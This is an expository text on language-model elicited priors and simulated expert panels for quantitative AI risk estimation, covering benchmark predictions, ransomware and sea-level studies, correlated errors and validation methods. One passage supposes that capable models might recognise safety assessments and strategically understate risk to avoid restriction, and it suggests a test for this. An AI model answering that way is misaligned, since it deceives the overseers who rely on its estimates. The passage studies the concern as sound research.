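Researchers also use language models to write priors for statistical models. A prior is the distribution an analyst assumes before looking at the data, such as the pooled failure rate that a plant combines with its own records. In *AutoElicit* (Capstick and colleagues, 2024), a language model plays a domain expert and writes the priors for a model that predicts, for instance, which patients have a urinary tract infection.

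An invented example shows when this helps. Suppose a model needs a number for how strongly fever indicates an infection. The language model suggests 1, with a standard deviation of 0.5, while records of ten patients suggest 3, with a standard error of 1. Bayes' theorem weights each figure by one divided by its squared uncertainty, which is 4 for the prior and 1 for the data. The combined estimate is

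(4 × 1 + 1 × 3) ÷ 5 = 1.4.

With 1,000 patients, the standard error falls to 0.1 and the weight of the data rises to 100, so the estimate becomes 2.9. The prior's effect on the estimate is large with few patients and becomes very small as more are added.

Capstick and colleagues found that these priors could improve predictions when few examples were available, and that the improvement was large for predicting urinary infections. The method's errors were often smaller than those the language model made when it predicted directly from the examples. Human experts can also describe what they know in plain language, and the language model uses their descriptions to revise the priors. This could save time for specialists who understand the subject but aren't used to expressing their beliefs as probability distributions.

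*Had enough of experts?* (Selby and colleagues, 2024) found that asking language models to play experts or non-experts had some effect on their priors, but giving them different specialties within psychology and neuroscience had no noticeable effect. The choice of model mattered more. Most models centred their priors for the typical effect size in these fields on 0.2 to 0.25, while GPT-4 centred its own on about 0.5. The models' priors for correlations had little in common with those of human experts.

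Selby and colleagues also measured how many observations each prior was equivalent to. GPT models consistently gave more confident priors than Meta's Llama models. If a prior has the weight of 500 observations and is wrong, 50 real observations will hardly correct it.

Testing whether such priors help is hard because a language model may have seen the data during training. *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?* (2026) addresses this by including 2026 data from New York City's Department of Finance and giving one of its language models no search tools.

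Jackson and colleagues point out that Capstick and colleagues tested their method on well-defined predictions, such as medical classification, and that the parameters of an AI risk model may be much more ambiguous. A hospital can also collect more patient records until they outweigh a poor prior, whereas the ransomware panel has no such records to correct its answers.

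## How accurate simulated expert panels are

Analysts can seldom check a simulated panel's answers against the truth. Nobody knows, for example, how often ransomware attacks would succeed with help from an AI system that does not yet exist. Researchers have instead tested the panels on questions with known answers, or repeated a study that human experts had completed and compared the two sets of estimates. The panels have done well at estimating benchmark scores and many probabilities, but less well at estimating open-ended quantities such as the number of attackers.

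The main tests used GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all released in 2025. Stronger models released since then may do better. The results may not carry over to other models, because the choice of model affects the estimates a great deal.

### Predicting benchmark scores

Lorenz and Fritz tested a simulated panel on three cybersecurity benchmarks with published results. Cybench and BountyBench have 40 tasks each. CyberGym has 1,507 tasks, in which AI agents must write code that exploits known flaws in open-source software. For each prediction, Lorenz and Fritz hid one agent's score and showed the panel the other agents' scores and a description of each agent. Five personas each estimated the hidden score once, and the panel's prediction was the mean of their estimates. The panel predicted scores for 20 agents on Cybench and 23 on CyberGym. On BountyBench it predicted 30 scores,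 because each of the ten agents has separate scores for detecting, exploiting and patching flaws.

| Benchmark | Correlation with true scores (GPT-5.1, Opus 4.1) | Mean error in percentage points (GPT-5.1, Opus 4.1) | Mean error from guessing the average of the other agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| BountyBench | 0.97, 0.95 | 5.7, 6.1 | 12.3 |
| Cybench | 0.97, 0.98 | 4.5, 4.9 | 20.0 |
| CyberGym | 0.91, 0.93 | 5.6, 4.9 | 16.7 |

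One Cybench task is worth 2.5 points, so an error of 4.5 points is about two tasks out of 40.

The BountyBench correlations overstate the panels' accuracy. The agents patched between 25% and 90% of the flaws but detected at most 12.5%, so a panel can get a high correlation just by predicting higher success rates for patching. Guessing the average for each type of task gives a correlation of 0.79. Within a single type of task, the panels' correlation was only 0.71.

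Lorenz and Fritz also checked calibration by grouping the predictions into ten bands and comparing the average prediction in each band with the average true score. The typical gap was between 1.6 and 4.1 points. On Cybench and BountyBench, chance could explain gaps of that size. On CyberGym, which has many more tasks, chance would rarely produce a gap above 0.6 points, but the gaps were 2.6 points for GPT-5.1 and 2.2 for Opus 4.1, so the panels were slightly miscalibrated.

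The largest gap on CyberGym was in the highest band, where the hidden agent outperformed every agent shown to the panel. The panel's inaccuracy there is worrying because risk assessors often need estimates for AI systems more capable than any that exist.

The panelists' ranges of plausible values were much less reliable than their best guesses. Depending on the benchmark, the ranges contained the true score in only 39% to 80% of cases. Lorenz and Fritz warn against reading them as confidence intervals. An analyst who entered them in a Monte Carlo simulation as 90% intervals would understate the uncertainty.

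GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5, which anyone can download, did about as well as the more expensive GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1. Llama 4 Maverick did much worse on Cybench, with a correlation of 0.74 and a mean error of 10.8 points. It was the only one of the five models that does not reason at length before answering.

These results show that a language model can combine known scores with general knowledge about AI systems to fill in a missing one. This is much easier than estimating what a score means for a criminal who attacks a company, which also depends on the company's defences, the criminal's other skills and the police. The average of the other agents' scores is also an easy baseline to beat, because it ignores everything about the hidden agent. A statistical prediction from that agent's release date or its results on other benchmarks would be harder for the panels to beat.

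### Evidence and memory

In an evidence-removal test, Lorenz and Fritz hid the names of the agents and the benchmark to see how much the panels relied on them. Going from everything anonymous to all the information restored raised the correlation from −0.22 to 0.97 on Cybench and from −0.40 to 0.92 on CyberGym. On BountyBench, the correlation within each type of task rose from 0.30 to 0.71.

A panel without useful information would be expected to produce negative correlations, so the ones here probably don't mean that the panels had the ranking backwards. Suppose three agents score 10%, 20% and 60%, and a panel that sees only two of the scores guesses the third by averaging them. It guesses 40% for the weakest agent and 15% for the strongest, because hiding a high score lowers the average of the rest.

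The improvement with names could also mean that the language models had seen the published scores during training. BountyBench and CyberGym came out after the training data for GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1 ended, but an early version of Cybench came out before. Lorenz and Fritz therefore asked each model for the agents' Cybench scores without showing it any other scores. GPT-5.1's mean error was 18.9 points, about four times as large as in the main test, and Opus 4.1's was 13.4 points, about three times as large.

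A second check included only agents whose results appeared after each model's training data ended. The error rose from 4.5 to 5.3 points for GPT-5.1 and from 4.9 to 6.7 for Opus 4.1, but only 11 and 8 agents remained, respectively, so chance could explain both increases. The two checks make it unlikely that memorised scores account for most of the accuracy.

The descriptions of the agents are a more likely source of leaks. Lorenz and Fritz generated them automatically, and the Cybench description of Claude 4 Opus refers to its "higher success rate". A panel can infer from this that the missing score is fairly high. Such hints wouldn't reveal the exact score, but they could help a panel rank the agents correctly.

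### Agreement with human experts

A simulated panel's agreement with human experts is weaker evidence of accuracy than agreement with known answers, because the experts may be wrong. It is also harder to interpret when the experts disagree with each other. In March 2025, Malcolm Murray and co-authors asked two human panels how likely attackers were to develop working malware if a given Cybench task was the hardest the attackers' AI system could solve. Across five tasks, the panels' averages differed by 16.6 percentage points.

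When Lorenz and Fritz put the same questions to simulated panels, GPT-5.1 differed from the first human panel by 5.0 points. The two human panels differed from each other by 16.6 points, so GPT-5.1 must have differed from the second by at least 11.6. Opus 4.1 differed from the first human panel by 12.8 points and tended to give higher estimates than that panel, while the second human panel gave lower ones, so Opus 4.1 and the second panel were probably almost 30 points apart. GPT-5.1 would be impressively accurate if the first human panel was right, but not if the second was, and nobody knows which was closer to the truth.

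All four panels gave higher estimates for harder tasks. Their averages were between 27% and 34% for the easiest task and between 38% and 82% for the hardest. The simulated and human panels differed most on the task "Unbreakable", where the language models gave 51% to 61% and the people gave 30% to 39%. The human experts had pointed out that teams took longer to solve this task than its technical difficulty would suggest, so it may have been ranked as harder than it is.

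The ransomware study by Murray and colleagues allows simulated and human estimates to be compared across a whole risk model. The simulated panel, which used Claude Sonnet 4.5, gave probabilities within 6% of the human estimates on average and never more than 15% away. Its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, were up to 70% lower than the human ones. The simulated and human estimates of how much AI increases the total risk sometimes differed by more than a factor of ten.

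The total can differ much more than its parts because the parts are multiplied together. If a simulated panel's estimates of the number of attackers, the attempts by each attacker and the damage per attack are each 60% lower than a human panel's, its total is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.064 of the human figure, or about a sixteenth, even if the two panels agree on every probability.

The close agreement on probabilities is also weaker evidence than it seems, because both groups saw the baseline figures and a probability can't exceed 100%. If the baseline is 70% and both groups expect AI to help a little, they will probably answer between 70% and 85%, whatever their reasons. A useful comparison would be how closely the experts' answers match the baseline itself, or the baseline plus a few points.

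Lorenz and Fritz repeated the ransomware study with GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1. For the hardest benchmark task, the panels gave these final medians:

| | Baseline without AI | Human experts | GPT-5.1 | Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 10 | 30 | 27 | 175 |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 | 400 | 310 | 900 |
| Attempts per year (product of the two medians) | 2,000 | 12,000 | 8,370 | 157,500 |

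GPT-5.1 predicted about 30% fewer attacks than the human experts, while Opus 4.1 predicted 13 times as many. An analyst can't adjust for this with a single correction factor, because the size and direction of the difference depend on the model. The panels were closer on the easiest task, estimating the number of groups. Their average first-round estimates were 12 for GPT-5.1, 17 for Opus 4.1 and 22 for the human experts.

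The panelists' written reasons do not explain the disagreement. Both simulated panels mentioned the same limits on growth, including police action and a saturated market, but disagreed about how much growth those limits would allow. Lorenz and Fritz had a language model sort 1,862 explanations from the human and simulated panels by the kinds of reasoning they contained. After accounting for the panel and the question, they found that the kinds of reasoning explained only about 2% of the variation in the estimates. A reviewer could find both panels' explanations sensible and still not know whether to expect 27 criminal groups or 175.

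Human experts also made apparent mistakes in this study. Murray and colleagues report that one expert, asked how much AI would help the attacker, gave a value a third of the baseline. Another gave the same answer for all five capability levels. In such cases, a simulated panel that disagrees with the human estimate may be closer to the truth.

SaferAI, which led the ransomware study, also published a separate test of the method, *LLM-Simulated Expert Judgement for Quantitative AI Risk Estimation* (2025), by Otter Quarks and co-authors. According to Jackson and colleagues, the test showed that simulated estimates of cyber risk can be coherent and move in plausible directions, but not that they are accurate. In those experiments, too, the simulated estimates resembled those of the more conservative human experts. Murray and colleagues conclude that their simulated panels may systematically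 underestimate total risk. Eight of their nine cyber models have no human estimates of AI's effect to check the simulated ones against.

### Sea-level rise

Lorenz and Fritz repeated an ice-sheet study to test whether simulated panels also work outside cybersecurity. In 2019, Jonathan Bamber and co-authors asked 22 specialists how much three ice sheets would add to sea levels by four dates under two levels of warming, which makes 24 combinations. For each combination, the experts gave low, middle and high estimates for snow accumulation, meltwater runoff and the flow of ice into the sea, or 216 numbers in all. Lorenz and Fritz had usable answers from 14 of the experts and repeatedly drew random groups of five to match the size of the simulated panels.

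For 2050 with high warming, both simulated panels gave medians of about 65 millimetres, compared with 120 for the human experts. For 2300, GPT-5.1's median was again about half the human figure, while Opus 4.1's was much closer, at 2.6 times GPT-5.1's. The uncertainty in all the panels' estimates rose, as it should, for later dates and higher temperatures.

Lorenz and Fritz conclude that the simulated panels follow human estimates at near dates and diverge at distant ones. The 2050 figures don't fit this description well, because the gap is only 55 millimetres but the simulated estimates are little more than half the human one. The human estimates were published before the training data for either model ended, so the models may have learned them, although they did not simply repeat them.

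### A ransom question with two readings

The largest disagreement that Lorenz and Fritz could explain came from the ambiguous ransom question in the ransomware worksheet. Most simulated panelists started from $165,000, the average over all victims, while the human experts started from the $550,000 paid by victims who pay.

The first-round medians show what happened as the AI system became more capable, and what changed when Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question.

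| Median ransom, in thousands of dollars | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 550 | 550 | 578 | 632 | 750 |
| GPT-5.1, original question | 180 | 190 | 205 | 210 | 220 |
| Opus 4.1, original question | 175 | 220 | 320 | 450 | 575 |
| GPT-5.1, reworded question | 575 | 600 | 625 | 650 | 700 |
| Opus 4.1, reworded question | 575 | 600 | 680 | 820 | 1,000 |

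With the original question, Opus 4.1's answer at level 5 was $575,000, not very far below the human experts' $750,000, because two errors partly cancelled out. Opus 4.1 started at less than a third of the human figure and then more than tripled its answer, whereas the human experts raised theirs by only 36%. Someone who compared only level 5 might wrongly conclude that Opus 4.1 had understood the question and GPT-5.1 had not. The reworded question corrected Opus 4.1's starting point, but its final answer was then a third higher than the human one, while GPT-5.1 stayed within 10% of the human medians throughout.

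The simulated panelists' reading was arguably more literal, since the question asked about all successful attacks. But it causes an error if the risk model also multiplies by the payment rate. With 100 successful attacks a year, the baseline ransoms should total $16.5 million. An analyst who enters $165,000 as the average payment gets $4.95 million, because the calculation applies the 30% payment rate twice.

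According to their reasoning traces (the text a model generates before its answer), all five GPT-5.1 panelists noticed that the worksheet was inconsistent. A human expert could have asked the facilitator what the question meant, but simulated panelists in this protocol had to choose an interpretation and continue.

Feedback then made the Opus 4.1 panel less accurate, because the one panelist that had read the question as intended cut its estimate by $300,000. If the other four had kept theirs, the panel's mean at level 1 would have fallen from $254,000 to $194,000, further from the intended $550,000. The Delphi method works best when outliers are more often wrong than the majority, but here the majority had misread the question in the same way.

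Human panels can have this problem too. In the discussion of *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, an online article about the cyber models, one of the modellers says that experts often disagree about what a question means, even when it concerns a very narrow step.

### Why simulated panelists agree too much

The simulated panelists tended to misread a question in the same way, whereas five people may misread it in five different ways. Simulated panelists also agree more closely in general. On Lorenz and Fritz's measure of spread within a panel, the first-round figures in the ransomware study were 0.73 for the human experts, 0.49 for Opus 4.1 and 0.10 for GPT-5.1. GPT-5.1's panelists therefore agreed closely before seeing each other's answers. After feedback, the figures fell to 0.55, 0.19 and 0.08, respectively.

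This is to be expected, because changing the persona moved the ransomware estimates much less than changing the model did. A persona affects which arguments a panelist mentions, but training determines how much weight those arguments get, and the panelists share the same training.

A little statistics shows why adding personas helps so little. Suppose each panelist's typical error is 10 percentage points. If the errors have a correlation of *ρ* with each other, the typical error of the mean of *n* panelists is

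10 × √(1/*n* + (1 − 1/*n*)*ρ*).

With five independent panelists (*ρ* = 0), the error falls to 4.5 points. With a correlation of 0.8, it falls only to 9.2, and increasing the panel to fifty reduces it only to 9.0. Nobody has measured the correlation for a simulated risk panel, so 0.8 is only an illustration.

Combining different language models should help more, but their errors are also related. GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1 come from different companies, yet four of the five panelists simulated with each model misread the ransom question in the same way. Both panels' sea-level estimates for 2050 were also about half the human figure. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Elliot Kim and co-authors, 2025) found a similar pattern on a larger scale. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time.

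Lorenz and Fritz liken the narrow spread to a result from simulated opinion surveys, in which language models reproduced people's average answers but not the variety of their opinions. They recommend judging uncertainty by the spread in the first round and the disagreement between language models, rather than by the spread after feedback. Disagreement between models would have shown the uncertainty about the number of criminal groups, for which estimates from GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1 differed by a factor of more than six.

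Individual simulated panelists' ranges can also be too narrow. Murray and colleagues found that human experts gave more weight to extreme outcomes as the AI system became more capable, which is reasonable because nobody has experience with such systems. The simulated experts' uncertainty did not grow in this way, and it was lowest for the best AI systems available at the time.

Narrow ranges can make a risk appear to fall. In two of the nine cyber models, espionage by a state and ransomware against large companies, the simulated panels estimated that the best AI systems of late 2025 reduced the total risk. This was partly because the panelists expected AI tools to mislead attackers or slow them down. But Murray and colleagues found that the panelists also often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline had, which lowers the mean.

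An invented example shows how. Suppose the baseline loss from an attack is most likely $600,000 but could be anywhere from $100,000 to $5 million. Under the PERT formula, the mean is

($100,000 + 4 × $600,000 + $5,000,000) ÷ 6 = $1.25 million.

A simulated panelist rates the attack as slightly worse with AI and raises the most likely loss to $650,000, but gives a range of only $400,000 to $1 million. The mean falls to about $667,000, so the estimated risk drops by almost half even though the panelist rated the attack as worse. An analyst should therefore check whether a fall in the mean comes from a lower most likely loss or only from a narrower range.

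### What forecasting tournaments show

Language models have a longer record in forecasting, where predictions can eventually be compared with what happened. In 2024, Philipp Schoenegger and co-authors combined the forecasts of 12 language models on 31 questions. They found no statistically significant difference in accuracy between the combined forecasts and those of a crowd of 925 people. However, the models shared a bias toward high probabilities, averaging well above 50% when only about half of the events happened.

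ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, regularly tests language models on new questions about future events and scores them by mean squared error, so lower is better. In October 2025, the institute reported a score of 0.081 for superforecasters, people with an exceptional forecasting record, and 0.101 for the best language model, GPT-4.5. The best models had already overtaken the general public. The institute projected that they would match superforecasters around the end of 2026 if the trend continued, with a range from late 2025 to early 2028.

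In a comparison run by the forecasting platform Metaculus for the second quarter of 2025, professional forecasters clearly beat a team of the best automated systems. But that summer, a system built by the British company Mantic finished eighth in a Metaculus competition with more than 500 entrants, most of them human. Language models have improved a lot since then, so the gap may have narrowed or closed.

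A good forecasting record is some evidence that a language model can weigh evidence and express doubt as a probability. But forecasting questions have an answer by a certain date, whereas risk models often need a rate under assumed conditions, such as how often an attack step would succeed if criminals had a certain AI system. A single attack is weak evidence about that rate, because it could easily succeed whether the rate is 50% or 60%. Reliably distinguishing those two rates would take about 200 comparable attacks.

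Forecasters can often start from a market price, an opinion poll or a long series of past figures. A panel that estimates how many criminals will use a future AI system has nothing comparable. In most forecasting tournaments, participants mainly estimate probabilities, while simulated panels have disagreed most about quantities with no upper limit.

Jackson and colleagues note that ForecastBench has not yet covered the technical questions that matter most for AI risk, though similar projects could. A tournament could include questions such as how many ransomware attacks a security company will record next quarter, or how the next AI system will score on a test of hacking skills. These questions are closer to AI risk than questions about elections or share prices, though the results would not directly validate estimates for future AI systems.

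### Whether AI systems should estimate the risks of AI

Even a panel with a good record would be open to the objection that it uses AI systems to assess AI systems, a problem Jackson and colleagues call circularity. The panel may share the blind spots of the system it assesses. If a language model's training data ends in 2024, most of the text about AI in that data describes weaker systems, so the model may underestimate how much newer ones can help an attacker. Human experts can be out of date too, but they can try the new system themselves.

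Simulated panels may also be biased. As AI systems become more capable, they may recognise when a question is part of a safety assessment and answer strategically. A model could give low risk estimates because high ones might lead its developer to restrict it. This wouldn't require a human-like motive, since training might have rewarded answers that make AI seem safe.

In existing studies, the models did not consistently give low estimates. Opus 4.1 predicted far more ransomware attacks than the human experts did, while Claude Sonnet 4.5, from the same developer, estimated much less additional risk. However, none of these studies was designed to test for strategic answers. Researchers could start by describing the same AI system to several panels under different names, including the name of the panel's own model, and checking whether the estimates change. A capable model might detect this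 test too.

Circularity could also develop over time if institutions publish simulated estimates and later language models are trained on them. A new panel would then agree with the old one partly for that reason, and an analyst could mistake the agreement for independent confirmation.

Defenders reply that these are reasons to test simulated panels and combine them with other methods, but not to exclude them. Human experts also have blind spots and interests, particularly if they work for AI companies, and there are too few of them to estimate every parameter. Jackson and colleagues favour more validation and combining automated estimates with human oversight. An analyst can also use one developer's models to simulate a panel that assesses another developer's system, which reduces the conflict of interest but not the errors that models from different companies share.

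Legitimacy is a separate problem, because policymakers may reject an estimate even if it is accurate. Jackson and colleagues point out that human experts have institutional standing that automated systems may lack. An official who restricts a product on the advice of nine named specialists can ask them to defend their judgement at a hearing, whereas someone else would have to defend the advice of a panel simulated by a language model.

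Supporters can answer that a simulated panel is in some ways more open to challenge. A company that disputes the result can change an assumption in the prompts and run the panel again, which it could not do with the original human experts. This helps only if the institution publishes the prompts and names the exact model version, and if that version is still available. The written reasons may also be incomplete. Opus 4.1's were in the ransom case, and a critic who read only those would not have known what to challenge.

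## Whether cheaper estimates can be checked and trusted

A company that reruns a simulated panel with a different assumption learns how much that assumption changes the estimate, but not whether either estimate is right. Screening, standard parameters and automation have the same limitation. They let each expert cover more hazards but add little evidence about how often the harms occur, and they can give many estimates the same error.

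### How shared errors add up

Suppose an institution adds up *n* estimates. Each has a typical error of σ, and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ. The variance of the total, which is the square of its typical error, contains σ² once for each estimate and ρσ² once for each of the *n*(*n* − 1) ordered pairs. The typical error of the total is therefore

σ√(*n*[1 + (*n* − 1)ρ]).

If 100 estimates each have a typical error of σ and their errors are independent, the typical error of the total is 10σ, because overestimates and underestimates largely cancel. If the correlation between each pair of errors, ρ, is 0.5, it is about 71σ. For example, suppose each of 100 hazards has an expected loss of $1 million and each estimate has a typical error of $500,000. The total expected loss is $100 million, with a typical error of $5 million if the errors are independent and about $36 million if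 ρ is 0.5.

Covering more hazards barely reduces the percentage error in the total when the estimates' errors are correlated. Going from 100 hazards to 1,000 cuts the error from 5% of the total to 1.6% if the errors are independent, but only from 36% to 35% if their correlation is 0.5. Even a correlation of 0.05 more than doubles the error in a total of 100 estimates, from 10σ to 24σ, where σ is the standard deviation of each estimate's error.

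Cheaper methods tend to raise ρ because they reuse the same materials. Assessors who take failure rates from the same table repeat its mistakes, as with the five valve leakage rates that depend on a single multiplier. A faulty rule in a fault-tree program affects every tree the program builds. If a language model misreads a type of question, as most simulated panelists did with the ransom question, it will probably misread similar questions in other risk models.

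Sharing may still make each estimate better. Suppose that separate teams are typically wrong by $3 million on each hazard, with independent errors, while a shared database is typically wrong by $1 million, with a correlation (ρ) of 0.5 between its errors. The database is more accurate for any single hazard, but its typical error for the total of 100 hazards is $71 million, compared with $30 million for the teams. The database is therefore better for the owner of one tank, but a government that wants a national total has a reason to pay for some independent assessments. Those assessments might also reveal an error shared across the database, which comparisons within the database can't do. Once someone finds that error, they can correct all 100 estimates.

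### Backtesting and sensitivity analysis

An insurer can check a flood model against flood records. Jackson and colleagues point out that AI risk modellers can't check their models of catastrophes this way, because the catastrophes haven't happened and near misses are poorly documented. Waiting for the catastrophes would defeat the purpose of the models, but modellers can still test the parts that describe more ordinary harm.

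In backtesting, an analyst runs a model on past conditions and compares the result with what happened. For example, a team could set the ransomware model's baseline using records up to 2022 and then predict the number of successful attacks in 2023. If the team had also used the 2023 records to set the parameters, a match would be weak evidence that the model works. The test also needs reliable records, and participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop noted that sources differ widely, especially on damage. If the model predicts 100 attacks while one source reports 60 and another 240, the test is inconclusive.

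A model can also produce a correct total from two wrong parameters. A model with 2,000 attempts and a 5% success rate gives 100 successful attacks, and so does one with 1,000 attempts and a 10% success rate, so both would pass the same backtest. If an AI system then adds five percentage points to the success rate, the first model gives 200 successful attacks and the second gives 150.

Backtesting the baseline will probably become harder. As attackers build AI into their operations in ways outsiders can't see, reliable records of attacks carried out without AI will become scarcer. Jackson and colleagues expect that researchers may then be able to measure uplift only by recruiting people for experiments.

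Even perfect records provide little evidence about very rare accidents. Rae, Alexander and McDermid (2014), in *Fixing the Cracks in the Crystal Ball*, observe that forty years without an accident hardly supports a prediction of one accident in a million years. If the true rate were a hundred times higher, one in 10,000 years, even a hundred similar plants would have a 67% chance of no accident in forty years. If it were one in 1,000 years, that chance would be 2%. Records from a large fleet can therefore reveal that an estimate is too low by a factor of 1,000, but may not reveal an error of a factor of 100.

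An analyst can do a sensitivity analysis without accident records, by changing a parameter, recalculating the result and checking whether the decision changes. In the original tank model, the expected loss is $10,000 a year multiplied by the detector's failure probability, so the $1,200 safeguard is worth buying if that probability is above 0.12. The owner and a sceptical reviewer only have to agree on whether the probability is above 0.12, not on its exact value.

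If a large change in a parameter hardly affects the result, errors in that parameter matter less. If the conclusion reverses within the parameter's plausible range, a single figure conveys too much confidence. But an analyst can vary only what the model contains. Lax maintenance doubled the expected loss in the tank example, but the original model had no variable for it, and changing the model's four numbers one at a time would not have revealed the omission.

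### Checking the ranking of causes

A model may identify the main causes of a risk even if its estimate of the risk's size is wrong. Analysts can use Shapley values, a method from game theory, to measure how much each cause contributes. They add the causes one at a time, in every possible order, and average how much each one changes the estimate.

Suppose that 100 attackers make one attempt each and succeed 5% of the time, for five successful attacks. An AI system doubles the number of attackers and triples their success rate, which raises the number of successful attacks to 30. The contributions to the extra 25 attacks depend on the order:

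| Order | Added by more attackers | Added by a higher success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers first | 5 | 20 |
| Success rate first | 15 | 10 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 10 | 15 |

Barrett, Murray and colleagues, who built the nine cyber models, used Shapley values to find which factors raised the risk in each one. They worked with logarithms because the factors multiply, and on a logarithmic scale each factor adds the same amount regardless of the order in which the factors are changed. For example, if the number of attackers doubles and their success rate triples, the risk rises sixfold. Doubling adds log 2 and tripling adds log 3, so the number of attackers accounts for log 2 ÷ log 6, or 39%, of the increase, and the success rate for 61%. Factors that raise the risk equally get equal shares, and the shares add up to the whole increase.

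Jackson and colleagues suggest testing whether the ranking of causes stays the same when different people make the estimates. Suppose a second expert thinks that AI quadruples the number of attackers but raises the success rate only by half. The result is again 30 successful attacks, but the number of attackers now accounts for 77% of the increase. Comparing only the totals would miss this disagreement about the cause. A government that believed the first expert would probably put more money into protecting companies, while one that believed the second might concentrate on deterring criminals.

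A stable ranking shows that a model is coherent, but the ranking can still be wrong. Panelists simulated with the same language model may all put the causes in the same wrong order. Each cause's share also depends on how the analyst sets up the calculation. *The Statistical Compass* (2026), a statistics text, explains that a Shapley value depends on the model, the population, the rule for combining factors and the scale. Barrett and colleagues calculated shares for both the best existing AI systems and a hypothetical system that solves every benchmark task. Analysts who compare rankings from two models should first check that both use the same baseline and level of AI capability.

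### Testing parts of a model and comparing several models

Analysts can also test one part of a model at a time. Jackson and colleagues propose doing this with randomised trials, such as one in which novice hackers attempt a challenge with or without an AI system. The analyst compares the trial's result with the model's prediction, then uses the result to update the model.

Suppose the model predicts that AI raises novices' success rate from 20% to 35%. A trial with 100 people in each group would measure the difference with a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. If the trial found no difference, the prediction would probably be wrong, but it could still be right if the trial found a difference of 25 points. The trial would provide no evidence about how many criminals will try the attack or what they will steal. When ten parameters are multiplied together, one that is too low by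 a factor of ten makes the total too low by the same factor, even if the other nine are exactly right.

The workshop's participants largely agreed that the field will need several models rather than one. Analysts can be more confident in the results if models with different structures give similar ones, and can look for the assumption responsible if they differ. Weather forecasters already average the predictions of several models and give more weight to those that predict more accurately. AI risk modellers can average their models too, but they have no track record of predicting catastrophes from which to calculate the weights.

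Agreement between models is also weaker evidence if they use the same data. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), explains the effect of shared evidence using two experts who put the chance of a catastrophe at 15% and 20%. If the experts have independent evidence and an analyst starts from 50%, both answers are reasons to lower the estimate, and the combined figure is about 4%. If they have read the same articles, the analyst should look for a compromise between their answers. Lohn's method for this case, logarithmic pooling, gives about 17%. An analyst who mistakes shared evidence for independent evidence would therefore underestimate the risk by a factor of about four.

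### Whether quantitative risk assessment works at all

The checks so far concern individual models, but Rae and colleagues question whether anyone has shown that quantitative risk assessment itself works. They examined what people use it for, identified three claims behind those uses, and searched for studies that test those claims.

The strongest claim is that the estimate of total risk is accurate enough for decisions such as whether a plant meets a safety limit. NUREG-1150, the NRC's study of five plants, used a limit of five in a million per reactor-year for the risk of an early death. The estimates for two reactors were ten times lower, so they had to be accurate to within a factor of ten to show that the reactors met the limit. But when European teams assessed the same chemical plants from common data, their answers often differed by more than a factor of 1,000, and in some cases by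 a factor of a million. Two answers that far apart can't both be right, so Rae and colleagues call the claim false.

This seems a fair judgement of the method in general, though it doesn't show that every assessment is inaccurate. The teams could also choose their own methods. A prescribed method, such as the Dutch one, would bring their answers closer together without making them more accurate.

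The second claim is that putting numbers on risks improves safety more than similar work without numbers. In 2004 the risk analyst George Apostolakis defended quantitative assessment for the improvements that come from doing the analysis rather than for the accuracy of the total. He argued that engineers need numbers to rank scenarios, combine knowledge from different fields, communicate, and see where more research is needed. Rae and colleagues find this plausible but untested, because nobody has compared the results with a control group. The weakest claim, that quantitative assessment does some good, is easier to accept but would hardly justify such an expensive method.

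A cheaper assessment is easier to justify when its benefit is modest. But if the benefit comes from doing the analysis, automation could remove much of it. Engineers who build a fault tree learn how their plant can fail, and they would probably learn less from reading a simulated panel's answer. An institution could test this by asking some design teams to build their own models, giving others an automated assessment, and having the rest work without numbers. It could then count the distinct chains of events leading to harm that each group identified.

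Rae and colleagues think that good quantitative assessment probably makes systems safer, and they do not recommend replacing it with qualitative assessment. They think that qualitative assessment has many of the same flaws, and that regulators need some estimate of a risk's absolute size. They advise being sceptical of any particular result and using the analysis mainly to find ways of managing the risk.

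### Describing uncertainty without probabilities

Lohn objects instead that a single probability mixes up randomness and ignorance, and argues that ignorance dominates for the most extreme AI risks. If you have seen three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank, you might put the probability of rolling a star at 1/3. But the three unseen sides could all be blank or all have stars, so the probability could be as low as 1/6 or as high as 4/6.

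Lohn calls the lower figure Belief, which is the strength of the evidence for an outcome. He calls the higher figure Plausibility, which is what remains after subtracting the strength of the evidence against the outcome from one. The gap between them, 3/6, measures ignorance. He suggests that experts give three numbers that add up to one: their certainty that a catastrophe will happen, their certainty that it won't, and their ignorance. For the die, these are 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6.

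These numbers can show where a disagreement lies. In one study, sceptics put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 0.1%, and a more concerned group put it at 25%. Lohn shows that both groups could have the same certainty that a catastrophe will happen, 0.0005. The sceptics might have a certainty of 0.4995 that it won't happen, and the concerned group only 0.0015. Dividing the certainty that it will happen by the sum of the two certainties gives 0.1% for the sceptics and 25% for the concerned group. The groups would then disagree only about the evidence against a catastrophe and how much they don't know. Nobody asked the groups for these certainties, so they may not match what the groups believed.

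When experts disagree, the result of calculating with these numbers can depend on which rule the analyst uses to combine them. One common rule counts the conflict as ignorance, and another redistributes it. Lohn acknowledges this problem and adds that experts are still trying to quantify something unknowable, and may be less accurate with unfamiliar measures than with probabilities. He also notes that cyberattacks are common enough for statistics to be useful, so his argument applies more strongly to existential risks from AI than to the baseline of a ransomware model.

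Defenders of probabilities reply that people still have to choose. An honest estimate that the tank's owner can expect to lose between $200 and $5,000 a year doesn't settle whether to buy a $1,200 safeguard. An owner who turns it down to save money is in effect assuming that the detector fails less than 12% of the time, and writing that probability down lets other people challenge it. Plausibility is also a poor guide for a regulator with many hazards to rank, because it could be close to 1 for nearly all of them when little is known.

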